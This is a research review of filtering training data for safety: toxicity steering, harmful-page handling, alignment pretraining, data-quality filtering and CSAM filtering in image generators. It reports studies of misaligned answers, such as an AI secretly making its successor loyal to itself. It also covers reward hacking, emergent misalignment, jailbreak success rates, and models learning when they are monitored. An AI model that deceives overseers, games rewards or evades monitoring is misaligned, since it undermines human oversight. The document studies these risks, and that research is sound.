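| Steering | Toxicity, clean model | Loss, clean model | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
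| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model, but even weak steering made it less than half as toxic as the clean model. The benefit was largest when 4chan made up 10% of the training data. Above that share, steered toxicity rose again but stayed below the clean model's.

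The proposed explanation is entanglement, the overlap between a rarely seen concept and unrelated ones. To test this, the researchers trained a tiny model to store 12 patterns in only four internal dimensions. With 12 directions in four dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by at least √((12 − 4) ÷ (11 × 4)), or about 0.43. In practice, the common patterns had overlaps of around 0.8. A pattern that was rare in the training data overlapped more, but the difference shrank as the researchers added examples of it.

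The loss figures don't fit this explanation very well. If the 4chan model has a cleaner toxicity direction, the same steering should do less damage to everything else. But strong steering raised its loss by 0.61, against 0.28 for the clean model. The same setting may steer one model further than the other, so a fairer comparison uses settings that did similar damage. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one both gave a loss of a little under 2.9, and the 4chan model's toxicity was less than half as high, 8.2 against 19.8. On a second set of prompts, RealToxicityPrompts, the same comparison shows no advantage for the 4chan model, which scored 14.3 against 13.3 for the clean one.

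The benefit also appeared without steering, after direct preference optimisation, a common kind of post-training that uses pairs of answers to make the better one more probable. The clean model then scored 38.9 on ToxiGen and the 10% model scored 27.5. This partly answers the objection that anyone with a private copy can leave the steering out, because preference training changes the weights. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates good answers, the difference was less than two points.

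The researchers also attacked the models with automatically generated jailbreaks, using 200 harmful prompts. Without steering, the attacks succeeded about 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, they succeeded on 46% of prompts for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. The 15-prompt difference could easily be due to chance.

These models had about a billion parameters, and offensive language may be an unusually easy case. A single internal direction could plausibly capture most of what makes a sentence abusive, but this is much less plausible for fraud or manipulation, which can consist entirely of polite sentences. The starting data was also artificially clean. An ordinary web corpus already contains plenty of abuse, so a developer who stops filtering might already have as much as is useful, and adding 4chan to that might be too much.

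### What to do with the bad pages

Maini and colleagues compared several ways of handling harmful web pages, including discarding them. They had rated pages from 0 (safest) to 5 (worst). After pretraining, they gave every model ordinary safety training, after which all of them refused nearly every harmful request. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, as a harmless customer might, and tried the harmful requests again.

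| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All pages, unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages rated 0, plus rewritten versions of those rated 1–3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on pages rated 4–5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model five percentage points worse, while every step that gave it an example of how to handle harmful material improved it. The refusals came from dialogues in which a user makes a request based on one of the worst pages and an assistant declines and explains why. Because each row adds to the one before, the experiment can't show whether the moral lessons would have worked as well without the rewriting.

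The researchers scattered a warning tag through unsafe passages so that the model learned to predict the tag near such text. When the finished model writes, a search procedure compares several possible continuations, discards the half most likely to lead to the tag, and chooses the most probable of the rest. Adding the tags only during fine-tuning left the success rate at about 30%, so adding them earlier seems to matter.

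Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, ran a harsher test than mathematics problems. They fine-tuned this project's published model on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The model then complied with more than 75% of harmful requests, and with more than 60% even when they used the search procedure.

### Dangerous answers from safe facts

Li, Tang and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn to give harmful answers from text that contains none. The real web is too messy to settle this, so they invented a world of drugs and their effects. Some sentences run forwards, from a drug to its effect ("drug B leads to heart failure"), and others backwards, from an effect to a drug that causes it. They counted only backwards sentences about harmful effects as dangerous, because a poisoner would look for a drug that causes a particular harm, while patients have good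 reason to ask about a drug's side effects. They pretrained small models on different versions of this text and then taught them to refuse dangerous questions.

Removing all the dangerous sentences didn't stop the model from giving dangerous answers. It gave them 31% of the time when an attacker supplied the first word of the reply, and 43% of the time after harmless fine-tuning, because it had inferred them from the side effects. Rewriting the dangerous sentences as warnings instead of removing them led to higher rates, 43% and 62%, presumably because a warning about drug B still names drug B.

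One filter made both attacks fail almost every time. It removed every mention of a harmful effect, forwards or backwards. But the model also lost much of its ordinary medical knowledge, so its accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%.

Their own method keeps the side effects in the pretraining text and inserts a short verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", after each passage. The model learns to judge what it has just written, and stops if the verdict is "unsafe". In the invented world, this cut the success rates of the two attacks to 7.6% and 2.2% without any loss of accuracy. It also worked in models of up to four billion parameters trained on real web text, as long as the developer kept control and could mix safety examples into a customer's fine-tuning data and prompt the model to start each reply with a verdict. Without those two protections, which a developer can't impose once the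 weights are public, fine-tuning on harmful answers raised the success rate of attacks from 7% to 79.5%.

### Stories about misbehaving AI

A chatbot's developer typically tells it that it is an AI assistant. If most of what the model has read about AI features HAL 9000 and Skynet, it might conclude that AI assistants deceive people, and act accordingly. Researchers call this "self-fulfilling misalignment" (a misaligned model pursues aims its developers didn't intend). Safety researchers' papers on how an AI might deceive its makers could also contribute.

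Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test. They used models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on about 550 billion tokens. Their baseline was the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*, and they trained a second model on data with nearly all discussion of AI removed. Their word list flagged any document that named an AI company, used a term such as "large language model", or combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills" or "deceives". It flagged 9.3% of the main corpus and 7.9% of the smaller corpus used in the last phase of pretraining, including a podcast transcript in the smaller corpus in which a speaker imagines humans in conflict with another intelligent species. They replaced the flagged documents with repeats of others so that the filtered model trained on as much text as the baseline.

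The researchers trained two more models on the unfiltered corpus plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving either badly or well in high-stakes situations. These documents were written as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and film plots.

They then gave the models 4,174 questions with two possible answers, one of them misaligned. In one question, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The table shows the share of misaligned answers on questions drawn from articles about AI safety. Random guessing would give 50%.

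| Pretraining data | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% |
| AI talk removed | 31% | 31% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 27% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 13% |
| AI talk removed, good examples added | 4% | 16% |

Before post-training, filtering helped a lot, and good examples helped much more. After post-training, the filtered model's lead over the baseline shrank from 14 points to four, while the model with good examples kept most of its lead. Combining the two methods was slightly better than good examples alone before post-training, but not afterwards. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the filtered model's lead was about six points.

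Tice and colleagues suggest that good examples did more than filtering because filtering removed the bad examples and left almost nothing in the training data about AI systems facing such choices. On personality tests, the filtered model's answers were closer to random than the other models', as though it had not clearly learned how an AI behaves. The good documents often described an AI that considered the misaligned option and rejected it, so they also taught the model to recognise such options.

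The good documents may also have had an advantage over the filter because the researchers wrote them to fit the test, with around 2,800 for each of 2,671 questions. To check for this, they tested the model on another 1,503 questions, based on textbooks, for which they had written no documents. Good examples cut misaligned answers to these from 40% to 6%, so the model hadn't merely memorised scenarios. But the same language model had written both sets of questions, in the same format and on similar subjects. More general stories, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion, improved the models far less. Stories about well-behaved AI may therefore do little unless they deal with the particular choices a developer is worried about.

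Surprisingly, the model trained with bad examples started out worst but ended up better than both the baseline and the filtered model after post-training. The researchers point to Li and colleagues' idea that post-training can more easily remove a behaviour the model has learned well. But the reversal happened only when the bad documents were spread over all of pretraining. When the researchers added them just at the end, misaligned answers rose to 74%, and post-training reduced them only to 46%. The researchers trained one model of each kind, at about $35,000 each, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs.

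Good examples also worked when added at the very end of pretraining, so a developer could try this on an existing model. After half a billion tokens of them and then post-training, 15% of the model's answers were misaligned. Adding good examples lowered average performance on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points, compared with about one point for filtering.

These gains may be smaller in practice than they look against this baseline. OLMo 2, an open model of similar size that the Allen Institute for AI built without these documents, gave 17% misaligned answers on the same questions, compared with 13% for the model with good examples. With the prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 8% for OLMo 2 and 9% for the model with good examples. More thorough ordinary training may achieve much of the same effect.

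### Whether good examples last

The effect of the good examples survived further training on 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions. But the examples did not reliably protect against "emergent misalignment", in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. After Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports, all four gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. For example, one recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

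Later studies disagree about how well the approach works. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews several that added such documents between pretraining and post-training. In one, the improvements lasted through reinforcement learning. In another, they tended to disappear when developers trained the model to reason at length, and the model showed no clear gain on realistic tasks. Tice's team hadn't tried reinforcement learning or training for long reasoning, though leading developers use both.

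Studies also conflict on reward hacking, in which a model cheats on its training tasks to get a high score. This can lead to misbehaviour elsewhere. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work at Anthropic in which training on documents that broke the association between cheating and being a bad AI eliminated the wider misbehaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training on synthetic documents did not protect models in this way. Until someone explains why the results differ, developers shouldn't rely on such documents as the only safeguard.

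### Very large models and junk text

All these experiments used small models, and filters may affect larger ones differently. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied filters meant to improve the quality of a corpus. They took random samples of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of one sample. The loosest filter kept half the text, and the strictest kept about 2%. They then trained models of different sizes on each version, for longer and longer, until performance levelled off or the researchers ran out of computing power.

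With little computation, models did better when trained on filtered text. But models with at least 330 million parameters did better when trained on the unfiltered text than on any of the filtered versions, after enough passes over it. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, showed no sign of doing so. The researchers conclude that with enough computation "the best data filter is no data filter", though they tested only some of the possible filters.

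A model with 330 million parameters did better when its training data included web pages with their words deliberately put in random order. A scrambled sentence about France and Paris still shows the model that the two words appear together.

Their explanation is that a large enough model can keep bad text from interfering with good. They prove this for a very simple model that has to learn several unrelated tasks at once. If the model has capacity *r*, its lowest possible error is

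σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + unavoidable noise

where each σ² measures how much one independent pattern contributes, from the largest to the smallest. The model learns the *r* largest patterns and misses the rest. Once *r* is at least the number of patterns, nothing is left to miss, so adding junk tasks costs nothing. In a smaller model, the junk competes with useful patterns for space.

Mohri and colleagues estimate that models trained on all of Common Crawl, unfiltered, would start to outperform those trained on a standard filtered version at around 10³⁰ calculations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs so far. Filtering for quality will therefore make sense for some time.

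These results don't show that safety filters are unnecessary. The study measured how well models predict text. A model scores better on this kind of measure when it predicts nerve-agent recipes or racist abuse more accurately, and safety filters are meant to prevent this for the recipes at least. The researchers also didn't give their models any post-training or test how they behaved. They accept that false text can do harm at any scale, since a model that is trained often enough on the claim that Copenhagen is the capital of France will probably learn it as fact. A consistent supply of bad examples of how AI assistants behave might have the same effect, since nothing would lead the model to treat them as junk.

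The study weakens one argument for safety filters, that removing ugly text improves the model anyway. If large models can learn something useful from scrambled web pages, they can surely learn something from a well-written novel full of obscenities, so an overcautious filter may hold models back more as they grow. Large models may also learn more from the small amounts of dangerous text that a filter misses. However, the medical filters that Rathi and Radford tested set larger models back further than small ones.

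### Knowledge and conduct

We can now test O'Brien and colleagues' suggestion that filtering works for exact knowledge but poorly for propensities against these results. Knowledge here means what a model can do when a skilled person tries to get it to, and propensities are which of those things it tends to do.

The results after post-training fit the suggestion fairly well. Training on only the safest pages made Maini's model easier to misuse. Removing discussion of AI gave Tice's model an advantage, but it had mostly disappeared once the model was trained into an assistant.

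Filtering still changed how the models behaved. Longpre's filtered models wrote less toxic text, and before post-training Tice's filtered model gave misaligned answers much less often than the baseline. Anyone who uses a pretrained model directly gets these benefits. Filters set the model's default behaviour, which later training can make better or worse.

Toxicity filters also remove knowledge, as the hypothesis predicts, including knowledge of what abuse looks like. A model needs that knowledge to detect abuse, and post-training seems to make use of it. The developer wants the model to understand racism without being racist, whereas with virology the developer wants the knowledge gone.

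In the invented world of drugs, removing examples of the bad conduct did not stop the attacks from working. Removing the underlying facts did, but it had serious drawbacks. This supports the hypothesis well, though the setting was very simple. It also suggests that people will tend to expand a filter aimed at conduct until it removes the facts as well, because the attacks keep working until then.

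The good examples in Tice's experiment are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because they changed the model's behavior and much of the change lasted through post-training. So pretraining can have a lasting effect on behavior, and the hypothesis holds for removing text but not for adding it. Removal leaves the model without an expectation about how to behave, and any later training can supply one.

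Nobody has compared the two kinds of filter under the same conditions. *Deep Ignorance* and Tice's experiment come closest, because they share a baseline model. The biology filter's effect lasted through 305 million tokens of hostile training, while the filter for text about AI lost most of its advantage during post-training. But that post-training used about four billion tokens and included safety examples that also improved the baseline. A fair test would remove biology text from one copy of a corpus and abusive text from another, then give both models the same post-training and the same attacks.

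Tice and colleagues think it may still be worth filtering out detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a misaligned model work out when someone is watching. On the evidence so far, it would make more sense to remove those technical papers than stories in which an AI deceives its makers. Safety researchers would notice the gap first, since they read the same papers and might want a model's help with them.

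## Filtering the training images of image generators

Text-to-image generators learn from pictures paired with captions. During training, the developer adds random noise to a picture, and the model learns to remove the noise using the caption. The finished model starts from pure noise and turns it into a picture that fits the user's prompt. It can often combine things that appeared only separately in its training pictures. For example, a model trained on pictures of blue bicycles and red buses, but no blue buses, can probably still draw a blue bus.

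American law defines CSAM as images of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18. A model can learn what children look like from family photographs and what sexual conduct looks like from legal pornography. To remove the model's ability to make abuse images, a developer would have to filter out not only CSAM but also at least one of these much larger and mostly lawful categories.

### The LAION-5B dataset

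LAION-5B is a list of links to about 5.8 billion captioned pictures, which the German nonprofit LAION compiled from a crawl of the public web. Developers download the pictures from these links, and the Stable Diffusion image generators were trained on parts of the collection. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, found many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in it.

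David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, searched the dataset for child abuse images without looking at the pictures. He sent the pictures' web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares a picture's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked the matches. He then searched the dataset for similar pictures and tested those too. 404 Media (2024) reported that he found more than 3,000 suspected images, about a third of which outside organisations had validated.

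The true number was probably higher. In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), Thiel said that about 30% of the addresses he checked no longer worked, and his "gut feeling" was that the dataset had contained two to five times as many abuse images as he found. LAION had tried to filter out such images with its own classifier and keywords. Thiel thought it could have caught every known image by asking a child-safety organisation for help.

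LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024 (LAION, 2024). It compared the dataset with about 16 million fingerprints from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 matching links. If it had removed only those links, anyone could have compared the old and new datasets and obtained a list of addresses of abuse images. LAION also left out around 65 million other entries from one version and around 176 million from a stricter one, including most sexual content, so the links to abuse images are hidden among the other removals.

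LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says much higher estimates are wrong. The number is an upper bound only for images that the organisations already had on file, since fingerprint matching can't find abuse that nobody has reported. Cleaning the dataset also didn't change existing models. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm comes from the models and that probably thousands of them were based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone.

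He came to think that removing a few thousand links wasn't enough. He mentioned more drastic options, such as removing all explicit material or all pictures of children. Thorn similarly advises developers to separate child-related content from adult sexual material in their training sets.

### Removing children from the data

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested the proposal to remove all images of children from the training data. They call this "concept filtering" because the developer removes a whole concept and not just the illegal images. They chose to filter out children rather than sexual content because it is easier to say who is under 18 than what counts as sexually explicit.

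Earlier filters had removed either too little or too much. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 left out pictures that a classifier scored as highly sexual, but other researchers found that the model could still produce explicit images. Another team removed every person from its training data and could no longer get its model to draw people, but few customers would want a generator with that limitation.

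Creţu and colleagues could not legally test whether their models could make CSAM, so they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. They removed images of children from the training data but kept other images of glasses, much as a developer might remove children but keep adult nudity. They filtered two public datasets this way, one of 2.3 million pictures and one of 34 million, and trained models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered versions.

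The first difficulty was identifying the pictures of children. The researchers compared more than 20 automated methods, and the best one found 94% of the child pictures in a labelled sample but wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without a child. On the larger dataset, the filter that was practical to run found 87%. They estimate that about 9,800 pictures of children remained in the smaller dataset and 519,000 in the larger. The filter removed 27% of the smaller dataset, although only about 7% of it showed children, so roughly three-quarters of the discarded pictures showed no children.

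They then measured how many attempts someone would need to have a 95% chance of getting at least one picture of a child wearing glasses, as judged by human raters. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

*Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026) reports that filtering added at most about ten attempts. With straightforward prompts, the filtered models needed 12 attempts when trained on the smaller dataset and nine when trained on the larger one, which implies that an unfiltered model needed about two.

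By the formula, each attempt succeeds at least 78% of the time if two are needed, and about 22% of the time if 12 are needed. So the filter cut the success rate by around 70%, but someone could make up for that in minutes by making more attempts. To raise the number of attempts needed to 1,000, a filter would have to cut the success rate to about 0.3%. Ana-Maria Creţu told Koltermann that filtering makes such pictures harder to generate, "but not hard enough to stop a determined user".

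The filter made the children in the models' pictures look older. Raters judged them to be about seven and a half on average in the unfiltered models' pictures and about 15 in the filtered models', but a sexual picture of a 15-year-old is still CSAM.

The results were worse for open-weight models. After the researchers trained them further on pictures of children, the filtered models needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones. The filter also had no detectable effect on how well a model could learn to depict a particular child, which is what matters most to a pupil whose classmates want to make fake nudes. That test used only three child actors and a few pictures, so it could have missed a modest effect.

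A perfect detector wouldn't solve this problem. To simulate one, Creţu and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model was trained. They couldn't get the model to draw Sprigatito from a prompt, but after further training it drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 pictures. They conclude that filtering images of children out of the training data offers limited protection for closed models and none for open ones.

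On closed models, filtering might give more protection when combined with other safeguards, a combination the study didn't test. Suppose a company's screening catches one bad request in five. Someone would then have a 36% chance of being caught if they needed two attempts and a 93% chance if they needed 12. Creţu and colleagues doubt that small barriers would deter people who are already breaking the law, but a filter that makes them repeat their requests still gives the company more chances to catch them.

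Children wearing glasses may also be a poor stand-in for CSAM. Glasses are a small, common accessory, and the test covered faces, not bodies or poses, so CSAM might be harder for a model to put together. On the other hand, models did better at the task when they trained on more data, and commercial generators train on billions of pictures. The researchers can't settle the question because the decisive test would involve trying to generate CSAM, which is a crime.

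### What the filter removes besides abuse

A child filter that worked perfectly would leave a generator unable to draw a child for a storybook or a vaccination leaflet. Even the imperfect filter affected pictures of other things. One of the filtered models had more trouble drawing a playground, because most of the playground pictures in its dataset had children in them. When asked for a "mother", the filtered models drew older women, without the babies that often appeared in the unfiltered models' pictures. When asked for a woman, one filtered model produced paintings and other stylised pictures more often than its unfiltered counterpart.

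In nearly all of these comparisons, a standard measure of image quality showed no significant change, because it averages over many subjects. The researchers also tried a filter with fewer false positives, which fixed some of these problems but caused others.

A larger dataset would help with playgrounds, since many images of them would survive the filter, but it wouldn't correct the skew in mothers' ages. If the filter removes images of young mothers more often than images of older ones, because young mothers are more often holding a baby, the remaining mothers will be too old on average, however large the dataset is.

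### How much the training data matters

Creţu's team compared filtered models with unfiltered ones. *No Safe Dose* (2026) varied the amount of unsafe training material to find out how closely a model's output follows it. The researchers trained versions of the same generator, each on up to eight million pictures, of which between 0% and 9.6% were unsafe. "Unsafe" covers nine categories, including violence, hate, weapons, self-harm and nudity. They gave each model 10,000 prompts, including 9,000 adversarial ones that were likely to produce unsafe pictures, and used a classifier to judge the results. They did not test CSAM.

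| Unsafe share of training pictures | Unsafe output, all prompts | Harmless prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

The first column of results is high because nine in ten prompts were adversarial, so it says little about everyday use. It does show that output gets less safe as the training data does, and that most of the damage comes early. The researchers summarise the pattern with a curve in which *p* is the percentage of unsafe training pictures:

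unsafe output (%) = 16.6 + 10.6 × *p*¹·¹⁶ ÷ (1.2¹·¹⁶ + *p*¹·¹⁶)

Unsafe training pictures can add at most 10.6 points to unsafe output, and half of that increase occurs when only 1.2% of the pictures are unsafe, the natural level in the researchers' collection. A filter that misses many unsafe pictures may therefore achieve very little. Cutting the unsafe share from 9.6% to 5% lowered unsafe output by less than a point, compared with four points for cutting it from 1.2% to zero.

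The proportion of unsafe pictures mattered more than the number. With the same 96,000 unsafe pictures in the training data, 20.6% of output was unsafe when the dataset held eight million pictures and 26.2% when it held one million. Training one model for twice as long, so that it saw each unsafe picture twice as many times, made almost no difference.

Filtering had the clearest effect on nudity and sexual content. It had no consistent effect on hate or self-harm, perhaps because these depend more on context than on what a particular thing looks like. Filters aimed at sexual material therefore seem promising, at least while the developer controls the model.

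But when trained on no unsafe pictures, the model still produced unsafe output 16.6% of the time. To check whether the classifier had missed some unsafe pictures, the researchers removed every picture that any of four classifiers flagged, which was another 15% of the data. The figure fell only to 13.6%. Their pictures mostly came from other image generators, so they also tried real photographs from the web, and the figure rose to 23.1%. They think the model combines safe pictures into unsafe ones, just as it can combine a child and a pair of glasses.

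Changing the text encoder reduced unsafe output more than filtering the training data did. The text encoder is the part of a generator that turns the prompt into numbers, and developers usually use a ready-made one. With SafeCLIP, an encoder trained to ignore unsafe meanings, the model trained on filtered data produced 9.6% unsafe output. With the same encoder, the model trained on unfiltered data produced 13.0%, which is still lower than the rate for filtered data with either of the two ordinary encoders.

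Filtering did not measurably reduce picture quality. This is not very surprising, because the filter removed only 1.2% of the pictures, while Creţu's removed more than a quarter. The quality scores were also averages, of the kind that barely changed when playgrounds were missing.

The benefit shrank, however, when the researchers fine-tuned their models on about 3,000 attractive pictures that all four classifiers rated safe. Unsafe output from the cleanest model rose by 8.7 points, to 25.3%, and its lead over the model trained on 1.2% unsafe data fell from four points to 1.3. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning made the pictures more realistic, which made classifiers more likely to flag them. If so, part of the rise reflects greater realism, but a more realistic picture of violence may also be more harmful.

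### Accidental and determined misuse

Image generators sometimes produce pictures that users never asked for, so one might expect filters to help ordinary users most. *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI* (2024) gives the example of a prompt for "a gorgeous woman" that produced a nude. Researchers at ATHENE (2026), a German cybersecurity research centre, made 400,000 erotic images with six widely used generators, always asking for adults. All six produced some images of people whom the researchers classed as minors, and these made up as much as 36% of the output. In Germany, even unintentional possession of such images can be a crime.

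*No Safe Dose* found that filtering reduced unsafe output only on adversarial prompts. Removing all the unsafe pictures from a dataset that was 5% unsafe reduced unsafe output on those prompts by about a third. Harmless prompts led to unsafe pictures about 1% of the time whatever the training data, and the researchers attribute even that to classifier error, so the paper doesn't support the idea that filtering prevents accidents in general.

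An "adversarial" prompt doesn't necessarily come from a determined user, though. Many of the prompts came from sites where people share the pictures they generate, so some of those people probably just wanted something violent or sexual and would have settled for whatever they got. Similarly, the people in ATHENE's experiment ask for sexual pictures, which *No Safe Dose* wouldn't count as a harmless prompt, but they aren't trying to get pictures of children.

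Filtering could plausibly help these users much more than it hinders determined ones. Creţu's filter cut the success rate of a single attempt from about 78% to 22%, which is the figure that matters for someone who generates one picture and stops. For someone who keeps trying until it works, the filter only raised the number of attempts from two to 12. However, Creţu's prompts asked for children outright. Nobody has tested whether a child filter reduces the number of minors who appear when a user asks for adults, and ATHENE's experiment would be a good way to test this.

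Even determined abusers may prefer models that need little retraining. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) argues that a small number of models made most of the growth in fake sexual images possible. These models were trained on web data that included pornography, had published weights, and had poor safeguards. The same pattern is now appearing in video. Abusers' concentration on these models suggests that filtering matters to them, even though they can retrain a filtered model. But these models differ from others in several ways, so we can't tell how much of their popularity is due to the training data. It's also unclear what would happen if every new open model were trained on clean data, since the old ones would still be available.

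### Survivors' images

The case for removing real abuse images doesn't depend on any of these results. Removing them probably has very little effect on what a model can do. The 1,008 links that Thiel's team at Stanford validated made up 0.000017% of LAION-5B. On the curve from *No Safe Dose*, removing such a small share would lower unsafe output by far less than a thousandth of a percentage point. However, the curve wasn't designed for shares this small or for this kind of image, and generators can memorise individual pictures, especially ones that recur. Thiel's team thought the images were probably influencing what models produce. Still, a developer who cared only about what the model can do could easily decide that removing the images wasn't worth the trouble.

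The Stanford group's second reason, according to Fortune (2023), was that the images reinforce the earlier abuse of real victims, some of whom appear in the dataset several times. Every developer who downloads the pictures makes another copy of them, whatever the model learns from it.

For this reason, developers must remove every known abuse image, however few there are. This also takes little effort, because a developer can compare fingerprints without anyone opening a picture. The IWF, the British charity that runs one of the main hotlines, asks developers in its policy statement *AI-generated child sexual abuse* to use its list of more than three million fingerprints for this purpose.

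This argument doesn't support removing all images of children or all lawful nudity, which developers can justify only by the effect on what models can do. But it does apply to some images that aren't CSAM. Thiel found many intimate pictures in LAION-5B that their subjects had probably never agreed to publish, and told Hendrix that "somebody's nude mirror selfie" had no place there. LAION also removed up to 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported as leading to private information about children, although nothing in the pictures was illegal.

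Stable Diffusion 1.5 had already learned from abuse images. Thiel's report recommended that, where feasible, platforms stop distributing models based on it unless someone had added safeguards. His concern was mainly what people do with the models. Safeguards don't solve the problem for someone who objects to the use of the images itself, because the model was still made partly from pictures that nobody should have used.

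## Whether bans on abuse images hinder screening and testing

Creţu and colleagues tested pictures of children in glasses because the experiment that would have answered their question is illegal. A company that wants to know whether its new image generator will produce CSAM has the same problem. Some researchers therefore think the ban on abuse images partly backfires.

### How the ban could backfire

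The argument goes like this:

1. Making or possessing CSAM is a crime, with no general exception for research.
2. Developers therefore test something else, or don't test at all.
3. They release models with weaknesses that direct testing would have found.
4. People use those weaknesses to make abuse images, and this does more harm than the ban on testing prevents.

The first step is true in the United States. The Constitution partly protects pictures of invented children, but this doesn't help a tester much, because nobody knows which kind of picture a prompt will produce until the model has produced it. The protection is also narrow. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?*, a law firm's guide, cites the Anderegg case, in which a federal court let charges over pictures of invented children go ahead.

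There is good evidence that the bans limit testing. Kale and colleagues report that some developers test only harmless stand-ins and others avoid the subject. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that his team would do more testing if it could, "but we don't, because there's so much uncertainty" about which parts are legally risky. When one of Thorn's own detection models performs badly, the engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who are allowed to store child sexual abuse material.

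The law has also limited research on safer testing methods. In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) developed a way to audit models without producing pictures. They chose not to optimise the models' inputs, because optimised inputs might have led a model to generate CSAM, and a court might have taken the attempt as a sign of intent.

Few companies discuss the subject in public, so it is hard to say how much testing the law prevents overall. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts test for child sexual exploitation material, but did not explain how.

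The evidence for the last two steps is much weaker. Nobody has compared developers who have legal protection with similar developers who don't. The usual example is Grok, which undressed people in photographs when users asked, but xAI could have found much of that weakness legally by testing Grok on pictures of consenting adult employees. More direct testing would also do little about the open models that offenders retrain. Pfefferkorn's argument is most persuasive for mainstream services, which tens of millions of people use every day.

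Even if all four steps are right, they show only that applying the CSAM ban to safety testers might do more harm than good, not that the whole ban does. A legislature could fix that problem by exempting testers.

### Security research as a precedent

Pfefferkorn cites the Justice Department's 2022 policy of not prosecuting good-faith security researchers as a model. In a newspaper article summarised by Newser, she wrote that the department adopted the policy only after major hacks by Russian adversaries, and that Congress shouldn't wait for a similar disaster with AI.

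In both software security research and CSAM testing, fear of prosecution deters people who want to fix a system much more than people who want to abuse it. But a researcher can find a flaw in a bank's software without hurting anyone, while a successful CSAM test produces an abuse image. In *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a case study on labelling AI content written with Meinhardt, Pfefferkorn wrote that with CSAM "the harm is done as soon as the content is created".

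Testers could reduce this harm by never starting from a photograph of a real child and by having software, instead of a person, check the results. Using software would also spare employees from looking at the images, which can cause lasting trauma. But a generator that has memorised pictures of a real victim might still reproduce that child's likeness. The company couldn't simply delete the picture, because American law requires companies to report such material and keep what they reported for a year.

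Limiting legal protection to a company's employees and contractors, as Pfefferkorn suggests, would make it harder for offenders to pose as testers. But it would also exclude academics and other independent testers, who have less reason than the company to hide a bad result. Licensing a few outside organisations would be a reasonable compromise, and Britain has chosen a similar approach.

### Britain's offence and its testing defence

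Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* criminalises making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. The term covers any program, file or online service made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images or make them easier to create. It includes tools for drawn or other non-photographic images if those images are illegal.

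Before the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, making abuse images with AI was a crime in Britain, but owning a model trained to make them wasn't. The government's factsheet on the Act mentions an anonymous web page with links to models that generated images of 128 named victims of abuse.

According to the factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", because it is aimed at people who optimise models to create abuse images. The Act's wording mostly supports this, since a general-purpose generator is not made or adapted for that purpose. The Act also provides defences for someone who received a generator unasked and didn't keep it for long, and for someone who had no reason to suspect what it was. The communications regulator Ofcom and the intelligence agencies also have defences.

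Another defence covers acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A company might argue that safety testing prevents crime, but it would have to prove this after prosecutors had charged it, so few companies would want to risk testing their models.

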